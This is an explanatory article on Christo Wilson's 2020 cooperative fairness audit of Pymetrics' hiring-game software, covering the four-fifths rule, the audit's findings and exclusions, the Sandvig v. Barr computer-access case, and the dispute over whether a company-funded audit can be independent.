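# Christo Wilson on what outside audits can establish, and the dispute over audit independence

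## Christo Wilson and the 2020 audit of Pymetrics

Christo Wilson is a professor of computer science at Northeastern University who investigates how companies' algorithms treat users. His audits found a glitch that made Uber charge some customers more than others, and showed that Amazon and travel websites sometimes display expensive offers more prominently than better deals, according to Northeastern University's *Northeastern professor who makes tech company algorithms transparent recognized* (2019). In summer 2020 he led a team that audited Pymetrics, a startup whose software screens job applicants for employers. Pymetrics paid the university for the audit, which has since become a standard example in the dispute over whether such audits are independent.

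On *Algorithm Audits*, the web page where he posts his audit contracts and reports, Wilson defines an algorithm audit as an independent evaluation to find out whether a system does what its maker claims and to look for hidden problems that may cause unfairness or bias. Some of his audits are permissionless, meaning the company neither knows about them nor consents to them. The Pymetrics audit was a different kind, which the team had to name.

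*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021), the conference paper on the audit, starts from a distinction that Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues drew in 2020. In an internal audit, a company's own employees examine its system. In an external audit, experts with no tie to the company and no privileged access do so, for instance by sending queries through a public interface. The Northeastern team called its work a cooperative audit because its members did not work for Pymetrics, but the company let them read its source code and internal documents. This arrangement gives outsiders a far better view of the system than an external audit would, but the company knows that they are looking. To make up for that, the team kept its methods secret. Pymetrics knew little more than which part of its product the team would examine and that the team might use fake data.

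### How Pymetrics built a model

Pymetrics made a separate model for each job at each client. As Wilson and Ghosh's paper describes it, the process ran roughly as follows.

1. A Pymetrics job analyst asks the client what the job involves and how the client measures performance in it.
2. Employees who already hold the job play twelve short games adapted from psychological studies. Nobody wins or loses; the software records how people play, as 64 numerical features in the code that the auditors saw. The high performers, typically 50 to 100 people, form the "in group".
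3. Pymetrics draws an "out group" from its database of past players, chosen to resemble the people likely to apply.
4. A support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, learns what sets the in group apart from the out group. It treats each player as a point in a space with one dimension per feature and looks for the boundary that best separates the two groups.
5. A Pymetrics data scientist tests candidate models on the bias group, a set of past players who had volunteered their gender and race. It usually holds more than 10,000 people, with the demographic groups in equal proportion.
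6. Pymetrics deploys the most predictive model that passes. Applicants play the games, and the model sorts them by score into three tiers. Typically those at or above the 70th percentile are "Highly Recommended", those between the 50th and 70th "Recommended", and the rest "Not Recommended".

The client then decides whom to interview, perhaps after reading résumés. If no model is both predictive enough and fair enough, the analyst goes back to the client to rethink which employees to use as the example.

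A model built this way selects applicants who resemble a company's current high performers. If those employees are mostly white men, and white men play the games somewhat differently from other people, the model may select white men more often even though it is never given anyone's race or gender. The test on the bias group is meant to detect this.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The test relies on one number, the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women. The selection rates are 0.60 and 0.45, so the impact ratio for women is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75.

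This model fails the four-fifths rule, which sets the threshold at 0.8. With 48 women, it would have just passed. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group under a rule that is neutral on its face. The threshold is a rule of thumb. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers.

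The ratio also depends on where the employer draws the cutoff. A gap of ten percentage points gives a ratio of 0.83 when the rates are 60% and 50%, but 0.5 when they are 20% and 10%. A model can therefore pass at a lenient cutoff and fail at a strict one. Pymetrics promised in its documentation a ratio of at least 0.8 at both the 50th and 70th percentiles, the borders between its tiers.

The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US agencies issued in 1978, and it has lost much of its official backing since the audit. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment. The federal personnel office, OPM, then removed references to the guidelines from its regulations. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission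 (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, plans to rescind its own interpretive rules in the guidelines. The EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. These changes don't affect whether Pymetrics met the rule in 2020, but they weaken one reason the auditors gave for accepting it as their benchmark, which was that regulators had proposed it.

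### What the auditors examined

*Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, the report that Wilson, Mislove and colleagues gave the company, lists the materials they received. Pymetrics supplied eight code notebooks, which are documents that combine runnable code with notes and results. One was the blank template that its data scientists start from. Six came from recent client projects whose models had gone live. Pymetrics picked five of these at random, and for the sixth, the client had asked for extensive changes to the adverse impact testing. The last notebook came with the full dataset for a finished client project, and the team spent most of its time on it. At the end, the auditors watched a Pymetrics data scientist train, test and deploy a model live, to check that the company used the code they had read.

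They had five questions, all concerning the company's promise that every model it deploys satisfies the four-fifths rule.

### What they found

To assess correctness, the auditors checked whether the code calculated the impact ratio as the documentation described. It did, for all seven groups that the EEOC defines (men, women, and White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and multiracial people). The notebook also displayed the results to the data scientist at several points.

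To check for direct discrimination, the auditors looked at whether the models used race or gender as an input and found that they did not. The in-group and out-group data contained no demographic information or obvious stand-ins for it, such as zip codes. Demographic data still influenced the result, because the software used the bias group to decide which features to keep and which model to prefer. This is intended, but a model chosen partly for its ratio on the bias group will probably look a little better on that group than it would on new people.

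The third question was about circumvention. The auditors imagined a client who wants a biased model and can tamper with the in group at will. Such a client might submit only white men, or have one employee play the games 50 times and pass the results off as those of 50 people. The auditors made synthetic in groups of this sort, including some that over-sampled white men, and ran them through the code. Sometimes the search found no model that met the four-fifths rule, and the process stopped. At other times it found one that met the rule despite the skewed data. Wilson and colleagues counted both outcomes as failed attacks, because every path through the code led to the adverse impact test. This is good evidence about dishonest clients but little evidence about dishonest Pymetrics employees, who could bypass the code.

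The fourth question, on human safeguards, revealed the clearest weakness. Nothing in the software stopped a data scientist from training a model, skipping the bias test and uploading the model for use. Wilson and colleagues explain that the system hosting live models did not repeat the test because Pymetrics assumed its data scientists were trustworthy. Instead, the company required the data scientist to complete a checklist of more than 100 questions for each model, copy in figures such as each group's pass rate, and justify in writing any significant departure from the template. A second data scientist then reviewed the notebook and the checklist before release, so two people would have to collude to release a deliberately biased model.

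The auditors thought that this procedure offered "a reasonable level of assurance" against negligence and malice. They may well be right, but the evidence for this finding is weaker than for the one about clients. They attacked the code with bad data but did not try to get an untested model past the reviewers, so their conclusion here rests on expert judgment.

The fifth question was whether Pymetrics made unsound assumptions when it prepared its data. The team concentrated on missing values, which arise when players skip games or lose their connection. Pymetrics filled each gap with the whole population's median for that feature. This could misrepresent some groups more than others, because the gaps were unevenly spread and groups played differently. Black players in particular tended to have more gaps. Depending on the statistical test, 30% to 47% of the features had significantly different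 distributions for men and women, and 18% to 33% of the comparisons between racial groups showed such a difference.

The auditors tested how well Pymetrics' median estimated missing values. They took the 8,120 players in the bias group (out of 10,786) who had complete records, deleted between 10% and 50% of the values in each feature, and filled the gaps using seven methods. They then compared the results with the real data. Predicting the missing values with a decision tree was the most accurate method, and using the median was the least accurate.

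A poor guess matters for fairness only if it changes the outcome of the test. To check whether it did, the team retested the model Pymetrics had chosen for this client on versions of the bias group filled in by the better methods. The model still passed at every cutoff up to the 80th percentile, which is stricter than either cutoff Pymetrics used. Wilson and colleagues concluded that using the median did not substantively harm the fairness guarantee.

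They also trained new models on the better data, and their two accounts of the results differ. In the report, the decision-tree model was the fairest, but its recall (the share of true high performers that a model picks out) was 0.68, against 0.75 for the original. A model built with another method, "extra trees", was about as fair as the original and had a recall of 0.77. They suggest in the report that this model may be the best choice, and warn that other datasets might give other results. In the 2021 paper, which four Pymetrics employees co-wrote, Wilson and colleagues write that they could not find an alternative that outperformed the original in fairness or predictive performance, and they omit the figures "for brevity". The two accounts are compatible if "outperformed" means clearly better overall, but a reader of the paper alone would not learn that there was a fairer model with lower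 recall. The difference does not affect whether the original model met the four-fifths rule.

Wilson and colleagues wrote that they were "comfortable stating that pymetrics passed this audit, subject to the qualifications and limitations" they set out. Among other things, the audit covered only the company's standard process as it stood in summer 2020, and did not assess whether the games pick out people who will do the job well. Within those limits, they confirmed that Pymetrics' code tests its models as the company describes, and that the process produces models that satisfy the four-fifths rule. They could compare code from several client projects to check the first finding, but their statistical tests of the second used data from only one client.

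## What Wilson says an audit can and cannot establish

Wilson's definition gives an audit two aims, checking a company's claims and looking for hidden problems. Auditors can check a claim only if it is definite enough to compare with the code. The search for hidden problems has no natural stopping point, because auditors who find none may not have looked in the right place.

The Pymetrics audit mostly pursued the first aim. In the 2021 paper, Wilson and colleagues advise auditors to insist that companies clarify their criteria for matters like fairness "ahead-of-time". They think their audit succeeded largely because Pymetrics had already documented practices that "could be objectively evaluated". If a company promises only that its software is fair, it can answer any bad result by saying it meant a different kind of fairness. Pymetrics had promised an impact ratio of at least 0.8 at two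 particular cutoffs, and the auditors could have found that promise false.

Auditors must also state what they did not examine, which Wilson and colleagues consider just as important as defining what they did. Wilson shares these views with the paper's seven other authors, four of whom worked for Pymetrics. According to a footnote, the company contributed to the background, design and discussion but did not write or alter the audit's methods or results. The advice about criteria comes from the discussion, but the list of exclusions also appears in the report that Wilson wrote with three Northeastern colleagues and no one from the company.

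### What the audit left out

Northeastern and Pymetrics set the audit's scope in a contract in March 2020. The auditors agreed not to question the company's choice of the four-fifths rule and the impact ratio, although researchers have proposed many other measures of fairness and have shown that some of them are mathematically incompatible. They accepted this choice because Pymetrics thought the measure best suited to screening applicants and because regulators had proposed it. In the 2021 paper they concede that the choice may put legal compliance ahead of other ideas of fairness, such as whether a test predicts job performance equally well for different groups.

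They also agreed not to question Pymetrics' decision to test for bias after training a model. Other methods correct for bias before or during training, but these need complete demographic data on the people in the training set, which employers may be unwilling to share.

A third agreement concerned combined groups, such as Black women. A model can satisfy the four-fifths rule for race and for gender and still violate it for a combination of the two. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply, and the model passes 40 Black women, 60 Black men, 60 White women and 50 White men. It passes 100 of 200 women and 110 of 200 men, so the impact ratio for women is 0.91, and the ratio for Black applicants is the same. But Black women pass at only two-thirds the rate of Black men or White women.

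In the report, Wilson and colleagues explain that they left out combined groups, such as Black women, because the EEOC does not consider them protected. According to the fuller explanation in the 2021 paper, Pymetrics was interested in studying these groups, but making a model fairer may mean accepting one that predicts less well. Doing so to meet a standard that regulators had not set "could create grounds for legal dispute". This is a reason for Pymetrics not to adjust its models for Black women, but a weaker reason for the auditors not to measure how the models treated them. The auditors could probably have done that with the race and gender data in the bias group.

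Companies may not want such a measurement. Cathy O'Neil, who founded the auditing firm ORCAA, said in The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) that she most often loses work because lawyers fear an audit will find a problem that the company can't fix and could no longer plausibly deny knowing about.

The auditors had no data from a new set of numerical and logical reasoning games, so they could not assess how those games affected fairness. They also made no statement about customized models, so an employer that uses one can't rely on the audit. A client could have Pymetrics add or remove game features, change which demographic groups it tested, or replace the four-fifths rule with another criterion.

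The auditors also did not examine Pymetrics' annual checks on models already in use, and their list gives no reason for this.

The largest exclusion was validity, meaning whether the games measure human abilities and whether those abilities matter for the job. Wilson and colleagues did not investigate this because, as computer scientists, they considered it beyond their competence. Wilson repeated the point in April 2022, in HR Brew's *What does an “audit” for bias in automated hiring tech really mean?* He said Pymetrics had passed overall, but that he had not tested whether it selected people who would be good at the job. "I don't feel entirely qualified to do that work," he said, because the games drew on cognitive science and "I'm not a cognitive scientist."

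### Whether the games measure anything

The four-fifths rule compares how often groups pass and doesn't measure whether the right people passed. An employer could satisfy it, on average, by choosing applicants by lottery.

The regulators who wrote the Uniform Guidelines did not overlook this. As Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, explain, the guidelines treat validity as the gold standard for a hiring test. They accept three kinds of evidence for it:

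- test scores correlate with results on the job, such as sales
- the test resembles the work, as a coding exercise does for a programmer
- the test measures a characteristic that the job requires, such as leadership

Validity usually comes up in court only after a plaintiff has shown a large gap in selection rates. The employer can then defend the test as valid and necessary for the business, but the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less harmful alternative would have cost little. An employer whose test passes the four-fifths rule is therefore less likely to have to prove that the test works. When Raghavan and colleagues searched the websites of 18 vendors in April 2019, the only validation evidence they recorded for Pymetrics was a "small case study".

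Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2022), in *A Silicon Valley love triangle*, object that audits of hiring tools often cover a narrow range of concerns "set in advance" by the developer, mostly bias by race and gender, and cite the Pymetrics paper as an example. They argue that asking whether a tool works as intended is no use if the intention is unsound. One of their examples is software that judges applicants' trustworthiness from video of their faces. Even if it scored men and women equally, its decisions would still be arbitrary if faces do not reveal trustworthiness.

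They propose that auditors fill in a matrix for each tool, recording its name, its stage in the hiring process, its goal, data and function, the assumption behind it, and the intellectual history of that assumption. For Pymetrics, the assumption is that gameplay predicts success at work. They trace this to eugenics, specifically the idea that ability is innate and that tests can reveal it.

Sloane and colleagues filled in the matrix from public information and historical research, without testing the games. Their entry is therefore poor evidence that the games fail, since a test with disreputable origins might still predict who does a job well. But they correctly identify the assumption the product depends on, which the audit did not test.

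They are only partly right about who set the scope. Pymetrics chose the standard, and the auditors agreed in advance to several of the exclusions. But the auditors kept their tests secret from the company, and they said they left out validity because they lacked the expertise to assess it. To fill that gap, Sloane and colleagues propose putting psychologists, social scientists and historians on audit teams. HireVue, another hiring-software vendor, did something similar by hiring two firms. According to HR Brew, ORCAA assessed bias and Landers Workforce Science assessed validity.

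The 2021 paper already contained the main reply to this objection, which is that narrow, documented claims are the ones auditors can test objectively. That is a good reason not to ask auditors to rule on, say, the ethics of hiring people by their gameplay, but a weaker reason to leave out validity. Pymetrics also claimed that its models identified people likely to perform well, and researchers can test that by comparing applicants' scores with their later performance. Wilson and colleagues suggest such studies themselves. They call the games' efficacy an open question and urge Pymetrics to publish the validation results it had shown them in a confidential presentation.

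Companies may also present narrow claims as broad ones, and an auditor's stated exclusions, though necessary, help only those who read them. Pymetrics' chief executive, Frida Polli, told TechTarget that an algorithm performing above the four-fifths rule was "basically free of bias". That conclusion is too general, given what the auditors said they had excluded. HireVue met the same criticism in January 2021, when it announced that ORCAA had found its predictions to "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The Markup reported that ORCAA had examined one hiring test for early-career candidates. HireVue replied that its press release said so and that it had published the full report.

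### What the cooperative audit could not see

The Northeastern team read source code that no outsider could have obtained, but they had to trust Pymetrics, which supplied it. They assumed that the documents, code and data they received represented what the company used. Pymetrics also drew the random sample of five client projects. The live demonstration at the end was a useful check, though a Pymetrics employee gave it. Wilson and colleagues say they had no reason to doubt the company's sincerity, and nothing they report suggests deception. But their audit would probably not have caught a company determined to deceive them.

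Wilson and colleagues were also unable to check whether the bias group resembled real applicants. The group had equal demographic proportions, but it would be representative only if, for example, the women in it played the games the same way as the women who apply for a particular job. They had two doubts about this. Only players who had answered an optional demographic survey could enter the bias group, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. The players had also come from applicants to Pymetrics' earlier clients, and the auditors did not know who those clients were.

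Pymetrics gave the auditors evidence on both points. It had compared its own survey with demographic data from four clients, and about 5,600 people appeared in both. Across demographic groups, people were more willing to reveal their demographics to Pymetrics than to the clients. The company also reported that its players came from 191 countries, with about 40% in the United States, and that its models covered jobs in 16 of the 23 major groups in a US government list of occupations. The auditors found this somewhat reassuring but saw no guarantee that the bias group would suit every job.

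They then argued that their doubts had limited importance because Pymetrics said it retested deployed models on real applicants and replaced any that failed. This is the weakest step in their reasoning. Retesting would catch a model that passed on the bias group and failed in use, but it was one of the processes they had not audited, so they were relying on the company's word about the treatment of real applicants.

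### What outsiders can see

Wilson had already studied hiring software without such cooperation. In *Investigating the Impact of Gender on Rank in Resume Search Engines* (2018), he, Le Chen, Ruijun Ma and Anikó Hannák examined the tools recruiters use to search for candidates on Indeed, Monster and CareerBuilder. They searched for 35 job titles in 20 US cities and collected the rankings of about 855,000 candidates.

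The researchers estimated the probability that each candidate was a man, then used regression to test whether that probability predicted rank after controlling for visible features such as education, experience and how well the job title matched the search. To check the result, they repeated the analysis on men and women with very similar profiles. Requiring exact matches would have left under 1% of the candidates, so they grouped values into ranges, such as five to eight years of experience.

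In the supplement, Chen and colleagues report 12 models, covering the top 100 and top 1,000 results on each site, with and without matching. Men ranked slightly higher in all 12, and the difference was statistically significant in 11. The coefficients imply that if a woman ranked 100th, a comparable man would rank between about 95th and 99th.

Controlled experiments showed that the sites did not use a candidate's inferred gender as an explicit ranking feature. The gap must therefore have come from something associated with gender, but the researchers could not read the code to find out what. They could adjust only for what a recruiter sees on the screen, so a hidden feature might account for some or all of the gap.

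The two audits have nearly opposite strengths. Chen and colleagues measured how real systems ranked real candidates but could not determine why. The Pymetrics team could trace how the code tested a model but did not observe how the model treated actual applicants.

Outsiders also face the problem that the content algorithms select changes constantly and soon disappears, as Wilson and six co-authors point out in *Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park et al., 2021), a survey of the field. Researchers can partly get around this by collecting results repeatedly. *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (2025) measures how long candidates stay in the rankings over several days, which affects their chance of being picked. It also finds minority groups under-represented near the top of many searches.

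### Sandvig v. Barr

Permissionless audits also carried a legal risk. In June 2016 Wilson, Alan Mislove, two other researchers and a media organization challenged part of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in court. This federal law makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorized access. The plaintiffs feared that prosecutors would apply it to researchers who broke a website's terms of service.

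The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's opinion in *Sandvig v. Barr* describes Wilson and Mislove's plan to create fictitious job seekers and job postings on hiring websites to test whether race, gender or age affected how the sites ranked candidates. Each fake profile or posting would state that it was not real, but the plan still broke the sites' rules against false information and fake accounts. The test would have given them more control than the 2018 rankings did, because researchers can make invented candidates identical in every respect but one.

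In 2018 the court dismissed every claim except Wilson and Mislove's that applying the law to their research violated their right to free speech. The government then argued that they had no standing to sue, since both had testified that they had no "concrete plans". Wilson explained that he had meant they had no software, timetable or assigned students yet. He already had funding and a research ethics board's approval, and the court accepted his explanation. Mislove testified that the risk of exposing his students to prosecution weighed heavily on him.

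On March 27, 2020, the court ruled that merely violating a consumer website's terms of service is not a crime under the CFAA. *Clarifying the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2020) recounts Judge Bates's observations that such terms are often long and complex, that they change frequently, and that most users don't know what they contain. Since the planned research was not criminal, he dismissed the case as moot without deciding the free speech question.

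The plaintiffs had won the point they cared about, but only from one judge, and no order prevented the government from prosecuting them. According to the ACLU of D.C.'s case page, *Sandvig v. Barr*, they appealed, then asked for a delay when the Supreme Court took up a similar case, *Van Buren v. United States*. Wilson joined the ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae* supporting Van Buren. While that case was pending, Inioluwa Deborah Raji told The Markup that auditors without access to a company's code still risked violating computer access laws.

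In June 2021 the Supreme Court ruled for Van Buren. It held that people exceed authorized access when they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off-limits to them, such as particular files or databases. Misusing access they already have is not enough. The ACLU of D.C. saw the ruling as confirming its victory and dropped the appeal.

The rulings reduced the risk of prosecution but did not give researchers a right to audit. DisputeSoft notes that the district court said website owners could still sue people who break their terms. *Another Court Significantly Limits the Scope of Criminal CFAA* (2020) lists other questions the court left open, including whether a company could withdraw a researcher's authorization by sending a cease-and-desist letter.

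## Whether an audit paid for by the audited company can be independent

Wilson's team avoided the obstacles to auditing without permission by reaching an agreement with Pymetrics, but Pymetrics paid for the work. In their 2021 paper, Wilson and colleagues admit that taking the money would raise "legitimate concerns about our objectivity". They tried to address those concerns through the terms of the contract, which Wilson posted online with the budget, his non-compete agreement and a lightly redacted copy of the final report. Such openness was unusual, since nondisclosure agreements almost always cover audit reports, according to The Markup's 2021 reporting.

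### The contract

Northeastern University's contract with Pymetrics set up the audit as a sponsored research project, to run from March 26 to July 31, 2020. These were the main terms:

- Pymetrics would pay the university $104,465 in three equal installments: on signing, on April 30, and within 30 days of the end of the project. The final report was due within 60 days of the end.
- Wilson alone would decide how to carry out the work, and the university would have "full and final editorial control" over the reports.
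- Pymetrics would see any publication 30 days before the auditors submitted it. It could have proprietary information removed, and could delay publication for up to 30 more days to file a patent application, but it could not edit the text or otherwise limit its release.
- If the findings were negative, Pymetrics could start fixing the problems during the 30 days and have the auditors describe the repairs in the publication.
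- Pymetrics could use the university's name in an initial press release, and could distribute the final report as long as it did not edit it.
- The university had to delete Pymetrics' data within 24 hours of the end of the project.

Pymetrics paid the university through a grant earmarked for the audit team, rather than paying the auditors personally. Wilson and colleagues report that all of the money arrived before they delivered their findings, so Pymetrics could not withhold payment over a bad result. The contract made this order likely but did not guarantee it, since the auditors could have finished their report before the last installment came.

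The non-compete agreement barred Wilson from taking a job with any competitor of Pymetrics. This protected the company's trade secrets but did little for his independence. The hope of future work with the client is more likely to bias an auditor's judgment, and the agreement, as Wilson describes it, did not address that.

The tests were less secret than the paper suggests. The work plan attached to the contract described an experiment in which the auditors would train models on data from a group made up entirely, or 90%, of white men, so Pymetrics knew in advance about the central test of whether a client could get a biased model past its checks. Nothing suggests that the company prepared for it, and the plan did not mention the tests on missing values.

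The contract called only for a report, which Pymetrics planned to give to its clients. The auditors and the company later agreed to write the conference paper together, and the four co-authors from Pymetrics included Polli, its chief executive.

### Why the auditors took the money

Wilson and colleagues gave two reasons for accepting payment. If people trusted only unpaid audits, many academics and investigative journalists could not afford to do them. Auditing is also difficult, skilled work, and graduate students did some of it, so an unpaid audit would have exploited people who have little power in a university. Before accepting payment, the team asked several academics who study online platforms for advice.

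These are good reasons to pay auditors, but they don't show that the audited company should pay them. Wilson and colleagues seem aware of this, since they rest the argument on "the absence of funding from neutral sources". They also acknowledge partial support from a National Science Foundation grant, so they had some neutral money, though they don't say how much of the audit it covered.

### The case against the arrangement

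*Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) uses the Pymetrics paper as its main example of research compromised by a conflict of interest. The ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) published the Pymetrics paper in 2021.

1. In medicine, company-funded studies tend to favor the company, even when their methods are sound. The bias enters through selective publication, slanted interpretation and other choices.
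2. Pymetrics paid for the audit and set its criteria, and its employees co-wrote the paper.
3. Readers therefore have reason to doubt the paper's independence, whether or not the tests were sound. Disclosing the conflict does not remove the doubt.
4. When a conference accepts a paper, it lends the paper authority, which a company can then use in marketing and lobbying.
5. FAccT therefore helped to certify a product that it should have helped people to question.

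Young and colleagues doubt that anyone would have submitted the paper if the results had contradicted Pymetrics' claims. They also fault the procedures of the conference, FAccT, because reviewers did not see the authors' names and full funding disclosures were not yet required at the review stage, so the reviewers may not have known who had paid for the audit. Wilson was on the conference's Executive Committee when it accepted the paper, although Young and colleagues don't allege that he influenced the decision. Their other objections are that the definition of fairness is narrow and that the paper doesn't discuss the unequal power of employers and applicants. They argue that products like Pymetrics' are useful to employers partly because they help protect them against discrimination claims.

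The medical evidence describes a tendency across many studies, so it is a reason to read a sponsored result with more suspicion, but it can't show that a particular result is wrong. The Pymetrics paper fits the pattern in one respect, because it left out the fairer model with lower recall that the auditors had described in their own report. There is no evidence that Pymetrics asked for the omission, but a reader worried about co-authorship would look for this kind of difference.

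The evidence on marketing is weaker than Young and colleagues suggest. They write that Pymetrics used the paper's acceptance in its marketing, but the company blog post they cite is from May 2020 and shows only that Pymetrics was publicizing the audit before the auditors had finished their work. HR Brew's 2022 report that the peer-reviewed results were available on Pymetrics' website supports their point better.

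Young and colleagues address their proposals to the conference:

- FAccT should lead the way in creating a field-wide registry of research funding, with data on laboratories, departments and whole institutions, so that disclosure does not depend on each researcher's honesty.
- It should bring in many more advocates and activists, perhaps as a majority of participants, and begin by paying some of them to join focus groups on what they would want from it.
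- It should hold open debates and move its workshops for critical work into the main program.

A registry would have told reviewers and readers more about the Pymetrics paper. None of these proposals settles who should pay for audits.

Young and colleagues disclose a social relationship with the founder of Parity, an auditing company they describe as a competitor of Pymetrics. The Markup identifies the founder as Rumman Chowdhury, who also co-wrote the critique by Sloane and colleagues. If disclosure doesn't remove doubts about Wilson, it doesn't remove doubts about Young and colleagues either, but most of the facts they rely on are in the published paper, where anyone can check them.

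Ryan Carrier, the executive director of ForHumanity, goes further and denies that such reports are audits, telling HR Brew that they are "a consulting gig". He says a real audit needs independent standards, certified practitioners and "no feedback loop" to the company. The Pymetrics audit had such a loop, because the work plan asked the auditors to suggest improvements. No one could have met his demand for standards in 2020, since HR Brew found that the industry still had no accepted standard two years later. Carrier has a stake in the question, because ForHumanity offers a certification course for AI auditors. But Wilson partly agrees with him, and told HR Brew that audits vary so much because there isn't "a sustained ecosystem" to support and direct them.

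### What the contract answers and what it doesn't

The contract guards well against the most direct kinds of influence. Pymetrics could not rewrite the report or stop the university from publishing a bad result, and it paid before it saw the findings. Young and colleagues do not discuss these terms. They question whether a negative paper would have appeared, which is a reasonable doubt about the joint paper because it needed the company's cooperation, but the auditors were free to publish negative results on their own.

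The 30-day delay is harder to justify. Wilson and colleagues modeled it on cybersecurity, where researchers often report a flaw privately so the company can fix it before attackers learn of it. The delay makes sense for a trick that would let a dishonest client get around the bias test, but less sense for a biased model already in use, which harms applicants whether or not anyone publicizes it. Chowdhury told The Markup that she had turned down audits when companies insisted on reviewing them before release.

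No contract between an auditor and a willing company can resolve some other objections. Pymetrics volunteered, and companies that expect to fail can decline, as O'Neil's experience with cautious lawyers suggests. So even if every company-commissioned audit were honest, the published ones would probably make the industry look better than it is. The auditors also hoped that their work would encourage other companies to take part, a sensible aim that nevertheless gives an auditor some reason not to alarm the next volunteer. No one can measure how much this mattered, if at all.

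The contract also let Pymetrics summarize the results as it liked. The company had to describe its relationship with the university accurately and could not edit the report, but neither term prevented Polli from overstating what passing the four-fifths rule means. And because the university had to delete the data, the auditors cannot rerun their tests or let anyone else do so.

HireVue's audit had similar problems and fewer safeguards. ORCAA interviewed employees, customers, job candidates and fairness experts, but did not examine the company's code or training data. HireVue told The Markup that it had not limited ORCAA's access and that ORCAA had asked to study a single use of the software. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) write in *AI auditing*, a survey of the field, that HireVue defined the scope. O'Neil told The Markup that she could not comment. The Pymetrics contract is public,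 so readers can check such a dispute against it. Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder of the monitoring company Arthur, complained that HireVue had turned a thoughtful analysis into "marketing collateral" and so undermined the whole field.

### Raji's alternative

Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who has conducted well-known audits of facial recognition software without the companies' involvement, has developed the fullest alternative. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) begin with the conventional types of audit. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own products. In a second-party audit, a customer or other contractual partner examines them, usually to check that the company has kept to the contract. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent body examines them, as when Facebook engaged a nonprofit to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar.

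Under these definitions the Pymetrics audit was a third-party audit, but other researchers would classify it differently. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) counts audits by the developer's contractors as second-party, which would include this one because, under the contract, Northeastern was an independent contractor. Birhane, Raji and colleagues call anyone under contract with the audited company an internal auditor, which would include Wilson's team.

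Raji and colleagues say this confusion is a reason to look at how an audit is actually arranged. They say a third-party audit may be practically the same as a first-party one if the company chooses and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and faces few consequences afterwards. Pymetrics paid for its audit and helped set the scope, but it also gave the auditors unusually wide access and could not keep the results private.

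Raji and colleagues criticize the Pymetrics audit by name. They say it compromised independence by letting Pymetrics help frame the questions. The contract supports this criticism, since it defined fairness as two conditions based on the company's own promise. They also say the contract restricted how widely the auditors could share their results, which is true only in a narrow sense. The auditors had to keep code, data and internal manuals confidential, and they blacked out a section of the report, but they could publish their findings, including unfavorable ones.

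To find out what makes audits work, Raji and colleagues compared 13 audit systems in fields such as finance, food and medicine. Ten were third-party systems, and in six of those the audited party chose and paid the auditor, as companies do when they have their accounts audited. Wilson's arrangement was therefore less unusual than his critics imply. But all six systems require auditors to be accredited, and Wilson faced no such requirement.

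They still conclude that companies should ideally not choose or pay their own auditors. In a two-year randomized trial that they cite, environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common pool than when the audited firm paid them. Other studies found that car owners tend to choose lenient inspectors, and that auditors of suppliers were more lenient with businesses they had inspected before. Much of this evidence concerns people who depend on repeat business, so it probably applies more strongly to a commercial auditing firm than to a university team doing one audit.

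Their main proposals are these:

- **Selection and payment.** A regulator or accreditation body would choose the auditor, or a central fund would pay. An oversight board could set standards, discipline auditors, require companies to change auditors and stop auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit. The model is the board that Congress created in 2002 to oversee the auditors of public companies, after the Enron accounting scandal.
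- **Accreditation.** Auditors would train and work to common standards. Raji and colleagues prefer accreditation to government licensing, because licensing tends to reduce the number of practitioners and the evidence that it improves quality is mixed. They want it to be open to journalists, law firms and public interest groups as well as academics.
- **Access and legal protection.** Vetted outsiders would get controlled access to a company's systems, for instance by sending tests through a special interface. Professional standards would help to define when auditors are liable, and those who misused what they saw, such as by selling it to a competitor, could lose their credentials.
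- **Disclosure.** Auditors would register every report in a database, with summaries available to the public or to people who make an approved request.
- **Choice of targets.** A national system for reporting harm from algorithms would help regulators decide which companies to audit first.

The last proposal addresses the problem that only willing companies get audited, which a better contract for Wilson could not have solved. The central fund would also address his worry about unpaid labor. But these proposals need institutions that did not exist in 2020, and Raji and colleagues deliberately leave open whether legislation, regulation or the industry should create them. The proposals are therefore a stronger argument about what governments should build than about what Wilson should have done when Pymetrics offered to pay.

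### Good audits without accountability

Even an independent audit may not make a company accountable. Raji told The Markup that an auditor can do "a quality audit and still not get accountability", because someone has to turn the results into consequences. An audit without consequences can even help the company. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) describes "audit-washing", in which powerful interests use audits to appear accountable without being so.

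Birhane and colleagues looked for the consequences of 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, and of audits by journalists, regulators, campaigners, law firms and consultants. The effects of the academic studies were often unclear. Journalists' audits had the most visible results, including a settlement in which the Justice Department required Facebook to stop using a targeting tool for housing ads. The comparison is rough because it sets the work of two of the most prominent news outlets against hundreds of ordinary academic papers.

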